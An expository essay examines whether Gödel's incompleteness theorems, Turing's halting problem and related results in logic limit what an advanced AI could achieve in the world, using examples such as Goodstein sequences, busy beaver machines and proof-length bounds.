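# Whether Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what an advanced AI can achieve

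## What Gödel, Turing and Löb proved

In 1931, Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems, which are results in mathematical logic about the limits of proof from a fixed set of axioms. Some writers think they limit machine intelligence, because a computer follows fixed rules and so there must be truths it can never reach. Whether the theorems would stop an advanced AI from achieving goals in the world depends on what they rule out, and on related results by Alan Turing, about programs that run forever, and Martin Löb, about proofs that concern proofs.

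### Theories, truth and proof

In logic, a theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be an algorithm that tells whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules, so that a computer can check any alleged proof. A computer can also list every proof in the theory by generating all strings of symbols in order of length and keeping the ones that pass the check. A theory "proves" a statement when some proof on that list ends with it.

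The standard theory of whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. It has seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, which on their own make up a weaker theory called Robinson arithmetic. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each property that a formula can express, but a program can easily recognise them. The usual set theory, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), is far stronger. Its axioms concern sets, but mathematicians can build the numbers out of sets, and ZFC is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Gödel's results concern theories that include at least basic arithmetic, and "theory" on its own here means one of those.

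An arithmetical statement is true or false of the numbers whatever theory we use, but it may be provable in one theory and not in another. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, gives the example of someone who believes in a giant purple boogeyman on the moon. The belief is presumably false, but it may be consistent with everything else the person believes about boogeymen. An inconsistent theory is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction.

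A statement is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Logicians also call such statements "undecidable", but the word has another meaning in computer science, where an undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. One question on its own is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

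### From the halting problem to the first theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually halts on a given input or runs forever. If the program halts, running it will eventually show this, but no amount of waiting can show that it will run forever. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and input. His paper also introduced the universal machine, the idea behind every programmable computer. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, treats the universal machine as a lemma on the way to the halting result.

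Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

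The step from here to Gödel relies on the fact that statements of arithmetic can express claims about programs. The lecture note *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* describes how to write, for any Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) and any input, a formula using only addition, multiplication and logical symbols, such that some number satisfies the formula exactly when the machine accepts the input. So "p halts on x" can be written as a statement about whole numbers.

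Now suppose that a sound theory T settled every statement of the form "p halts on x". The following procedure would then solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program p and input x.
2. Go through the proofs of T one by one, checking each.
3. Stop at the first proof that p halts on x, or that p does not halt on x, and output its conclusion.

Suppose a sound theory T, whose proofs a program can list, could prove or refute every statement of the form "program P halts on input x". A program could then solve the halting problem by searching T's proofs for one that settles the statement. The search would always end because T settles every such statement, and the answer would be right because T is sound. But no program solves the halting problem, so every sound theory of this kind leaves some statement of this form neither provable nor refutable. This is the first incompleteness theorem, in a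 version that assumes soundness.

Gödel's own proof took a different route, which also gives a recipe for turning the specification of any theory into a particular statement G. The theory proves that G is equivalent to "G has no proof in this theory". A proof of G would make G false, so if the theory is sound, G has no proof and is therefore true.

Soundness is a lot to assume, and J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. Aaronson gives an argument for this in terms of programs, and notes that a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene has a basically similar one. The argument replaces the halting problem with an easier-looking task called "consistent guessing". A program that does this task takes another program as input and outputs "yes" if that program would halt with the answer yes, and "no" if it would halt with the answer no. If the input program would run forever, either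 output is allowed, but there must be one. Suppose a program P could do this. Then we could build a program Q that takes a program's text, uses P to guess what that program would answer when given its own text, and outputs the opposite. When Q is given its own text, it halts because P always does, so P must guess its answer correctly. But Q outputs the opposite of that guess, so P cannot exist. Yet a consistent theory that settled everything would let us build P, by searching the theory's proofs until we found either a proof that the input program answers yes or a proof that it doesn't. If the program does answer, its finite run yields a proof of the correct verdict, and a consistent theory cannot also prove the opposite.

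For any consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic and has mechanically recognisable axioms, there is an arithmetical statement that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as an axiom does not complete the theory, because the enlarged theory meets the same conditions and so has such statements of its own.

Some theories that don't meet the conditions are complete. One is arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Alfred Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, are also complete. A program can decide every question expressible in the language of any of these theories.

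### A program that searches for a contradiction

The second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory proves its own consistency. The theory must contain a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, and "consistent" must have its usual formal meaning, that no proof in the theory ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The second condition matters because a theory can prove its own "consistency" under an artificial definition of "provable" that Rosser devised. For a consistent theory, that definition picks out exactly the same statements as the ordinary one.

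*godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* gives an argument for this theorem that also uses programs. The argument involves a theory T and a program M that searches T's proofs for a proof that M itself never halts, and halts if it finds one. If M halts, then T proves that M never halts. But T also proves that M does halt, because T can check the finite run, so T is inconsistent. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, M never halts". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that M never halts. M would then find that proof and halt, so T would be inconsistent.

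Let C be a program, similar to M, that lists the proofs in ZFC and halts as soon as it has found proofs of both a statement and its negation. C halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

"C halts" is an existential claim: some computation reaches a given result. If an existential claim is true, a finite run confirms it, and one can write that run out as a proof even in Robinson arithmetic. "C never halts" is a universal claim: something never happens, at any step, however long the computation goes on. A finite run can refute a universal claim but cannot confirm it. (Logicians write Σ1 for existential claims of this kind and Π1 for universal ones.)

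So if C halts, there is an elementary proof that it does. If C never halts, ZFC is consistent, and by the second theorem ZFC does not prove that C never halts. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson makes the same point about ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), which could prove that such a machine runs forever only if it were inconsistent. ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same machines to be non-halting, according to *Logical independence*, a wiki page from bbchallenge, a project on small Turing machines.

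The asymmetry is general because every true existential claim has a proof in every theory that includes basic arithmetic. So when a consistent theory of this sort fails to prove a true claim of one of these two kinds, the claim is universal. A universal claim that is independent of such a theory must be true, because if it were false, a finite counterexample would refute it.

Programs of this sort can be relatively small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed a machine with roughly 8,000 states that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, assuming a somewhat stronger theory is consistent. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, reports a later version by Johannes Riebel with 745 states, only slightly smaller than one by Stefan O'Rear.

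If ZFC is sound, it also cannot prove the false statement that C halts. Consistency alone does not rule this out, as we can see by adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, since a contradiction in it would give a proof in ZFC of ZFC's own consistency. Yet the enlarged theory proves that C halts, although C runs forever. Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, uses this theory to explain why mathematicians want axioms that are not only consistent but also imply that a machine halts only if it really does.

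### Statements a theory cannot settle, and assurances it cannot give

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to program behaviour in general. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide in every case which ones have it. The property must concern a program's outputs for given inputs, not how the program is written, so the theorem doesn't cover checking whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines, which is easy. A commenter on Aaronson's *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* points out that the same search through proofs works here, so for every such property and any sound theory, there is at least one program for which the question of whether it has the property is independent of the theory.

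Löb's theorem concerns a theory's statements about its own proofs. In the usual notation, □P is the arithmetical statement that the theory proves P. The implication □P → P, "if the theory proves P, then P is true", is called a reflection principle, and asserting it for every P amounts to asserting that the theory is sound. By Löb's theorem, a theory proves □P → P only if it proves P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem holds under the standard conditions on how the theory expresses provability, and the second incompleteness theorem follows from it easily (with 0 = 1 as P).

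These results describe two limits. There are statements a theory can neither prove nor disprove, and there are guarantees about itself that it cannot prove. Discussions of AI often confuse the two, perhaps partly because the consistency of ZFC falls under both, but they cause problems in different situations. An independent statement matters only to somebody who needs that particular statement, and a stronger theory may settle it.

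The missing assurance can matter even when P is an ordinary claim, such as "this bridge design will carry the load". Suppose a reasoner who works in T learns that another machine has found a proof of P in T, but has not seen the proof. To get from "T proves P" to P, the reasoner needs the reflection principle for P, which T proves only if it also proves P. So the reasoner cannot adopt this step in advance as a general rule. A stronger theory can prove the reflection principle for every P in T, but it cannot do the same for its own proofs.

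### Two common misreadings

Gödel's result is about deduction from axioms, though people often take it as a limit on all knowledge, or on science. The online notebook entry *Gödel's Theorem* points out that such deduction is far from anyone's only source of knowledge and is not even a very common way of reasoning in the sciences. An engineer, for example, can learn a beam's strength by testing it, without deriving it from Peano's axioms.

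That answer is right, though the theorem covers somewhat more than textbook proofs. Aaronson imagines a program that accepts or rejects "convincing heuristic explanations" of mathematical statements, such as the reasoning that persuades nearly everyone that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two), although nobody has proved it. If the program accepts explanations only for true statements, Gödel's argument applies to it unchanged, and there is a true statement for which it accepts no explanation. The argument requires a method that a computer can check and that never leads to a falsehood. Aaronson then weakens "convincing explanation" to "plausibility argument", which further thought might overturn. Gödel's argument now loses most of its force, because a plausibility argument is allowed to support a false statement. Experiment and statistical inference are fallible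 in the same way.

A statement is unprovable only relative to a particular theory, and the other misreading is to take it as unprovable in every theory. Any statement that one theory fails to prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. Some statements also have less trivial proofs in other theories. Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a principle of induction that goes beyond the ordinary kind.

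A proof from new axioms is only as good as the reasons for accepting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is currently no proof of arithmetical truths that ZFC cannot prove that mathematicians would regard as unproblematic and conclusive. Settling every arithmetical question would also require adding new axioms without end, as Aaronson says, and no algorithm for choosing them is infallible.

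## Does an unprovable truth put a goal out of reach?

In a short forum thread titled *Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?*, someone worries that no single formal system can prove everything people need to know about a powerful AI before they build it. The same worry applies to the AI itself. If its theory leaves some truths unproved, perhaps it needs one of them and will fail for lack of it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

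1. There are truths that the AI cannot prove.
2. At least one of its goals depends on such a truth.
3. The AI has to prove that truth in order to act well.
4. It has no other route, such as evidence or a stronger theory.

Gödel's theorem establishes the first premise, at least for an AI whose proofs all come from one consistent theory with axioms that a program can recognise. Adding axioms along the way does not change this if a fixed program picks them, because the AI's proofs then all belong to one larger theory of the same kind.

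The other premises are usually false. If an AI has to deliver 500 parcels across a city by six o'clock, its task almost certainly doesn't depend on whether ZFC is consistent, or on anything else its theory leaves open. Even if its routing method were guaranteed to find good routes only if some unproved conjecture about numbers is true, the AI would need only good routes to deliver on time, not a proof that they are good. For some assurance, it could test the method on last month's orders or take the conjecture as a working assumption.

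Even without Gödel's theorems, an agent could not completely prove that it would achieve a goal in the physical world. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that anything an agent proves about its environment depends on assumed prior probabilities and on its memory being reliable. An agent that waited for certainty about traffic would never send out a van, so it has to act on probabilities.

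### Deadlines and guarantees

A goal can sometimes depend on an unprovable truth. To see when this might happen, suppose the AI has a computable model of the world, meaning a program that computes the next state from the current state and the AI's action. A plan is a program that picks the actions.

Such a model is complete in that it fixes every state the modelled world will ever be in, but it can be incomplete in that a given theory may not answer every question about that world's whole future. The notebook entry *Gödel's Theorem* quotes the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who distinguishes how fully a set of axioms describes its subject from how much anyone can derive from them. Gödel's result concerns what can be derived.

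Any theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove or disprove a claim of the form "this plan brings about X by step N". The AI can run its model for N steps and check whether X occurs, and the run amounts to an elementary proof of the answer. It makes little difference if the model involves chance, as long as each step has finitely many outcomes with known fractions as their probabilities. A program can then go through every branch up to step N and add up the probabilities of the branches where X occurs.

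Without a deadline, "this plan eventually brings about X" is an existential claim. If it is true, a long enough run confirms it. The AI can search all plans together by running the first plan for one step, then the first two plans for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on. If any plan ever brings about X in the model, this search will find one, along with the run that proves it works. Incompleteness therefore cannot stop a search with unlimited time from finding a plan that works in the model. If no plan works, the search goes on forever, and because of incompleteness there may be no proof that it is hopeless.

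"This plan never causes Y" is a universal claim, and it can be independent. Take a plan that runs C, the program that looks for a contradiction in ZFC, and sounds an alarm if C halts. If ZFC is consistent, the alarm never sounds, but ZFC does not prove this. (Rice's theorem gives similar examples for other kinds of behaviour.)

| Claim about a plan | If true, does some finite run confirm it? | If false, does some finite run refute it? | Can a sound theory leave it open? |
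|---|---|---|---|
| It brings about X by step N | Yes | Yes | No |
| It eventually brings about X | Yes | No | Only when it is false |
| It never causes Y | No | Yes | Only when it is true |
| It brings about X again and again, without end | No | No | Yes, in either case |

Most of what we would call achievements, such as curing a disease, winning a war or building a factory, belong in the first two rows. Incompleteness affects open-ended guarantees first, such as a promise that a system will never do a certain kind of harm. Adding a time limit, as in "never causes Y in the next thousand years", moves such a guarantee to the first row if the model advances in time steps of some fixed length.

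### Two prizes

In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson describes a version of C for any theory F, a program M that halts if it finds a contradiction in F. Suppose a sponsor offers two prizes for bets on M, one if M halts within a trillion steps and the other if M never halts.

The AI can decide whether to take the bet on a trillion steps by running M for that long. This takes 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, on a computer that does a billion steps a second, and it doesn't require any view about the foundations of mathematics.

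Running M can never confirm the other bet, that M runs forever. If F is consistent, M does run forever, but F does not prove that it does. The theory F + Con(F), which adds to F the axiom that F is consistent, proves it almost immediately. An AI that trusts F has good reason to accept this axiom, so it can get its proof by moving to this slightly stronger theory.

The sponsor has a problem too, because watching M can never confirm that it never halts. The sponsor could pay at the start and demand the money back if M ever halts. An AI can accept this bet because mathematicians have used F for a long time without finding a contradiction, and if F is consistent, the AI keeps the money without having proved anything. Alternatively, the sponsor could pay only for a proof in F that M never halts. Winning would then require producing a text that passes a check, and if F is consistent, no such text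 exists, so neither a person nor a superintelligence can win.

If the contestants may write the program themselves, they can easily win the prize for never halting by submitting one whose only instruction is to go back to the start. Even very weak theories prove that this program never halts.

### Hibbard's finite universe

Every claim in the table that a theory can leave open concerns an unlimited stretch of time. Hibbard argues that no real agent has to deal with such claims, because the universe is finite. He relies on Lloyd's calculation, from quantum mechanics, that the universe can hold at most about 10^124 bits of information over the next trillion years, which allows no more than 2^(10^124) states. A trillion years also contains a finite number of time steps, about 3 × 10^62 if each lasts 10^-43 seconds, Hibbard's figure for the shortest meaningful time. (His book gives 5 × 10^61,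 about six times too low, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) The possible observations, actions and histories are therefore finite, and Hibbard concludes that an agent can reason about its plans in a theory whose variables range over a finite set.

In such a theory, every statement can be decided by a simple procedure that always ends with the right answer. Hibbard's example is arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where sums and products wrap around, so that 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 1. To decide the statement "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0", the procedure replaces "for every x" with three claims joined by "and", one for each number, and replaces "there is a y" in each of them with three claims joined by "or". That leaves nine sums to look up in a table. The statement is true because 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are all 0. "Some x satisfies x × x = 2" is false because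 the squares are 0, 1 and 1.

If a deterministic machine has a finite number of states, S, and no outside input, it must return to an earlier state within S steps, and from then on it loops. So we can find out whether it ever causes Y by watching it for S steps, because if it hasn't caused Y by then, it never will.

I think this argument is right, but S may be enormous. A memory of 300 bits, which would hold fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 states. Hibbard concedes that with a very large set of objects the expanded statements may be too long to work with, and that an agent may then have to search for ordinary proofs and fail to find some of them. The universe has room for only 10^124 bits, but a single "for every state" statement about the whole universe expands into as many as 2^(10^124) separate claims. Equations can often replace the tables, as he suggests, but there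 is no guarantee of a shortcut for the statement an agent needs.

Hibbard calls these difficulties "quite different" from the ones Gödel found, and logically they are. But for an agent with a deadline, it makes little difference whether a proof doesn't exist or is too long to write down.

### The cost of proofs

Hibbard also says that he could not find any analogue of Gödel's theorems for theories about finite domains. The second theorem does have a finite version, but it applies to ordinary theories with infinitely many numbers, and it concerns how long a proof must be, not whether one exists. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) discusses statements of the form "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, all of these statements are provable in T, since a proof can, in the worst case, check every string of up to n symbols. Harvey Friedman,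 who asked in 1979 how long these proofs have to be, showed that they need at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0.

When n is small this is hardly a restriction. According to Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák showed that T has a proof whose length is at most proportional to n. So an agent that will never read a proof of more than a billion symbols could, in principle, prove within T that it will never come across a contradiction. (This should not reassure anyone who doubts T, because an inconsistent theory would prove the same thing.)

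But a short formula can define a huge n, such as 10 to the power 10^100. The statement about this n fits on a page, and T proves it if T is consistent. Unless ε is below about 10^-98, the shortest proof in T has more symbols than the universe has bits, by the figure Hibbard uses. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the proof takes a few lines, because the statement is a special case of that axiom. So some truths have proofs in a theory, but even the shortest is too long for anyone ever to write out.

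Gödel had already announced a more general result of this kind in 1936. He considered a series of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, then adds sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that each theory shortens some proofs in the theory below it by more than any computable function can bound. This means that for any computable function of k, such as 2 to the power k or a tower of k twos, some theorem of the lower theory has a proof of length k in the higher theory, but its shortest proof in the lower theory is longer than that function of k. Buss notes that Gödel never published a proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971, proved the result for length measured in symbols, whereas Gödel had counted steps.

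Even a short proof may be hard to find, and Gödel (1956) asked how hard in a letter to John von Neumann. He considered the problem of deciding whether a formula in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there is", has a proof of n symbols. A machine can always decide this by trying every string of that length. Gödel wrote that the number of steps the best machine needs for the hardest formula grows at least in proportion to n, and he asked how much faster it has to grow. If a machine needed only about k·n or k·n² steps, he thought it could entirely replace a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. One could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the question.

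This would be true despite incompleteness and the halting problem. The only questions left unanswered would be those that no mathematician could answer from those axioms with a proof short enough to read.

The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can be seen as the first statement of the question whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. A program can quickly check a proof of n symbols, so Gödel's problem is in NP. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, so a method as fast as he hoped for would make P equal to NP.

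The search for plans works in much the same way. Suppose a plan has 30 steps with ten options at each, which makes 10^30 possible plans. A machine that tests 10^18 plans per second needs 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to test them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle plans only three steps longer in the same time. Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't apply here because every question has a deadline, but the answer still arrives far too late. In his letter, Gödel considers the possibility of cutting the work from N computing steps to log N or (log N)². For N = 10^30, that would be roughly 100 or 10,000 steps.

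Gödel thought such a fast method was entirely possible, but Buss argues against it. His premise is that discovering mathematics is inherently difficult, even for people and machines working together. He adds that some of this difficulty lies in determining whether certain statements have proofs of moderate length, and concludes that no method settles such questions quickly. His argument does not prove that P differs from NP, and someone who thinks a fast method exists but hasn't been found would reject his premise.

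The answer might also matter less to an AI than it seems, because φ(n) is set by the hardest formula of each length. An AI only needs to find proofs and plans for the problems it meets, and many of those have structure it can exploit. For example, a delivery company plans a route for 500 parcels without trying every possible order.

Pudlák connects these computational limits with incompleteness. He finds it very plausible that a theory sufficiently weaker than T cannot prove, in length polynomial in n, that no T-proof of n or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction. He adds that proving this must be extremely difficult, because it would imply that P differs from NP.

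### What new axioms buy

In the examples above, adding the axiom that T is consistent settled the bet on M and cut an impossibly long proof to a few lines. An AI could keep adding such axioms, a process Turing studied in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). It starts with a theory F0. F1 is F0 plus the axiom that F0 is consistent, F2 is F1 plus the axiom that F1 is consistent, and so on. Fω contains the axioms of all these theories, Fω+1 adds the axiom that Fω is consistent, and the sequence can continue from there.

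Turing showed that if a program runs forever, some theory in the sequence proves that it does, and that the proof comes as early as Fω+1. Aaronson calls this answer disappointing because of how Turing's proof works.

Fω has infinitely many axioms, so to define it we need a program that lists them. Suppose we want to prove that some program R never halts. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggests a simple way. The listing program outputs the axioms of F0 and then "F0 is consistent", "F1 is consistent" and so on, but it also runs R on the side, and if R ever halts it outputs 0 = 1. If R did halt, the theory on this list would be inconsistent. So as soon as we add the axiom that this theory is consistent, we can prove that R never halts. (Turing's own version has an axiom about the list's own consistency in place of 0 = 1, which is less blatant but has the same effect.)

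If R never halts, the list contains exactly the axioms of Fω. But to know this, we would already have to know that R never halts, which is what we wanted to find out. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, make the same point about such constructions in general, which define the axioms in a way that we can recognise as the natural one only if we know that the target statement is true.

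Solomon Feferman took the idea further in 1962 by adding a stronger reflection principle at each stage in place of consistency: for every property that a formula can express, if the theory proves that a particular number has it, then that number does have it. With these axioms, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in the progression, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* calls surprising. But the result does not provide a method for finding the truths. Some single paths through the progression prove all of them, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), picking out such a path is harder than picking out the true statements of arithmetic. According to *Progressions of theories*, a post to a logicians' mailing list, an extended theory expresses part of our mathematical knowledge if we know that its label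 really stands for a stage in the process.

So the progression can't replace reasons to accept the axioms. As Aaronson points out, an AI that doubts F shouldn't become more confident in F just by adding the axiom that F is consistent.

### Where the argument succeeds

The four-premise argument does work for some goals, including some that cover an infinite future. Suppose an AI receives an endless series of programs and must label each one "halts" or "runs forever", and it succeeds only if it never gets one wrong. By Turing's theorem, no program can do this. This is true even if the AI doesn't have to prove its labels, because the theorem rules out every computable way of choosing them, including educated guesses.

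This goal is impossible because it requires the AI to label every program correctly, however many it is given. An AI that happened to contain a table of the correct labels for the first million programs would get all of those right. If the goal were only to label most of the programs it met correctly, the AI would have an ordinary prediction problem.

The argument also holds for agents that are not allowed to act without a proof. If such an agent's theory is F, and F is consistent, it turns down the bet that M never halts, even if the money is paid in advance. The premise that the AI must prove the truth holds here because its designers built it that way. They can give it a stronger theory, but there will always be another bet that it turns down. Some people have seriously proposed such agents because a proof seems to offer safety. The difficulties get worse when the agent has to approve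 changes to itself.

Finally, one can design an environment to defeat an agent that relies on a particular theory T. For example, a button could release a reward unless T has a proof, at most n symbols long, that pressing the button releases the reward. If there were such a proof, pressing the button would release nothing. This could also be proved in T, by checking the first proof, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, there is no such proof and the button works. An agent that presses the button only after finding such a proof never gets the reward, but anyone who just presses it does.

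T does prove that the button works, but only with a proof of more than n symbols, so an agent that searched longer proofs could find it. The agent could also add the axiom that T is consistent, which allows a short proof by the reasoning in the last paragraph. To stop the agent again, the builder would need a new button designed for the new theory.

The builder has to run the search as well. If proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 strings of 20 symbols, and a machine that checks 10^18 a second would need about 300 million years to finish. A cleverer search would be faster, but 20 symbols is barely enough to state a theorem. It is much easier to build an environment that reads the AI's program and does the opposite of whatever the AI predicts, since it only has to run the AI once. That AI's predictions will always be wrong, although a bystander with the same information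 could easily make a correct one.

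## Known unprovable statements and whether a plan could depend on them

The bet on M and the reward button were both deliberate traps, but an AI that delivers parcels would run into an unprovable statement only by accident. Many people think this won't happen, because unprovable truths are complicated and mostly unimportant. Logicians have found many examples since 1931, some contrived and some fairly natural, so we can check this view against them.

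### Goodstein's sequences and other facts about whole numbers

The Gödel sentence G of a theory F is the most contrived example, since it concerns only its own provability. As a commenter on Aaronson's post points out, F proves "if F is consistent, then G". So a plan depends on G only if it depends on F being consistent. A contradiction in F would matter to an AI that uses F for all its proofs. But a contradiction in ZFC would not make bridges unsafe, because engineers' calculations need only a small part of ZFC, and people could redo them in a weaker theory.

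The notebook entry *Gödel's Theorem* originally listed only statements suspected of being unprovable in Peano arithmetic, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A reader then pointed out Goodstein's theorem, which is known to be unprovable in Peano arithmetic and is not about proofs or theories.

Reuben Goodstein published it in 1944. To build one of his sequences, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that 3 becomes 2 + 1 and 4 becomes 2^2. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 in the same manner, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence from 3 is short:

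| Base | Number in this base | After raising the base by one | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 = 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From base 4 on, the number is smaller than the base, so raising the base no longer changes it and only the subtraction has any effect.

The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83. The second term is 26 because 2^2 becomes 3^3 = 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and from here on only the base and the three digits change. The last digit falls by one at each step and reaches 0 in base 5. The next step borrows from the middle digit, which resets the last digit to one less than the new base, and the last digit reaches 0 again in base 11. In general, if the last digit is 0 in base b, it is next 0 in base 2b + 1. Applying this rule until all three digits are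 0 shows that the sequence reaches 0 in base 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 1. It therefore has 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 2 terms, a number with more than 121 million digits, while the sequence from 3 has six terms.

Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic does not prove this, although it proves every single case. "The sequence from 4 reaches 0" means that some term is 0, so computing the sequence up to that term would prove it. The counting argument above is a much shorter proof, and it also works in Peano arithmetic. Larger starting numbers need stronger forms of induction. Peano arithmetic includes each of these forms, but none that covers every starting number at once.

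We can prove the general theorem in set theory using ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. If we replace the base in every term of the sequence with the first infinite ordinal, each term becomes a smaller ordinal than the one before, and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends.

If an agent's plan requires the sequence from one particular number to end, the agent can therefore prove in Peano arithmetic that it does. The sequence from 4, however, takes too many steps for any plan to wait for its end. The agent needs a stronger theory only to prove that the sequence ends for every starting number, and ZFC, where mathematicians normally work, is strong enough.

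Paris and Leo Harrington had found a similar example in 1977. Among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this. Suppose we colour all the pairs from a set of numbers, or all the triples or larger groups of a fixed size, using a fixed number of colours. If the set is large enough, it has a subset of whatever size we asked for in which all these groups have the same colour. Peano arithmetic proves this. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the subset must have at least as many members as its smallest member, so {3, 10, 50} qualifies and {4, 10, 50} doesn't. Peano arithmetic still proves each case of the modified theorem, but only a stronger system, such as set theory, proves the general theorem. It is hard to think of a practical plan that needs all the cases.

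### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either. Adding an axiom to ZFC can settle the question, but mathematicians have not agreed on which one to accept, if any. Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which admits only sets definable in a certain step-by-step way, implies that the hypothesis is true, and some more recent axioms imply that it is false.

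This is a short and natural statement, and mathematicians cared about it long before Cohen. But no plan in a computable model of the world can depend on it. If ZFC proves an arithmetical statement with the help of the continuum hypothesis, it also proves that statement without it, and the same is true for the negation of the hypothesis. Whether a program halts is an arithmetical question, and so is whether a plan succeeds in such a model. (bbchallenge relies on a theorem of this kind, by Joseph Shoenfield, to treat ZF and ZFC alike.)

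### Friedman's search for natural examples

Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for statements about simple objects that can be proved only with strong axioms. One example from the early 1980s concerns trees (branching diagrams). Suppose we write a list of trees in which the first has at most k + 1 points, the second at most k + 2, and so on, and no tree fits inside a later one. Friedman showed that for every k there is a limit to how long such a list can be. ZFC proves this, but Peano arithmetic and some considerably stronger theories do not.

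Some of Friedman's other examples are meant to be unprovable in ZFC as well, and Yedidia and Aaronson based their machine on one of them. It concerns graphs whose points are finite sets of rational numbers, where only the order of the numbers determines which points are joined by a line. Friedman's statement is that every such graph contains a group of points, no two of them joined, that form a certain pattern. He relates it to large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so big that ZFC cannot prove they exist. According to bbchallenge, he has not published a proof that the statement is independent of ZFC.

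These statements don't refer to proofs, so they count against the idea that incompleteness affects only sentences that refer to themselves. But Friedman was looking for unprovable statements when he found them. As far as anyone knows, no practical problem has depended on one.

### How small an unprovable truth can be

The busy beaver numbers give a way to measure how complicated an unprovable truth has to be. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the obvious way to find it, which is to simulate every machine, discard those that never halt, and record how long the others take. Some machines soon fall into a repeating loop and are easy to discard, but others run forever without doing anything so obvious, which makes them hard to identify.

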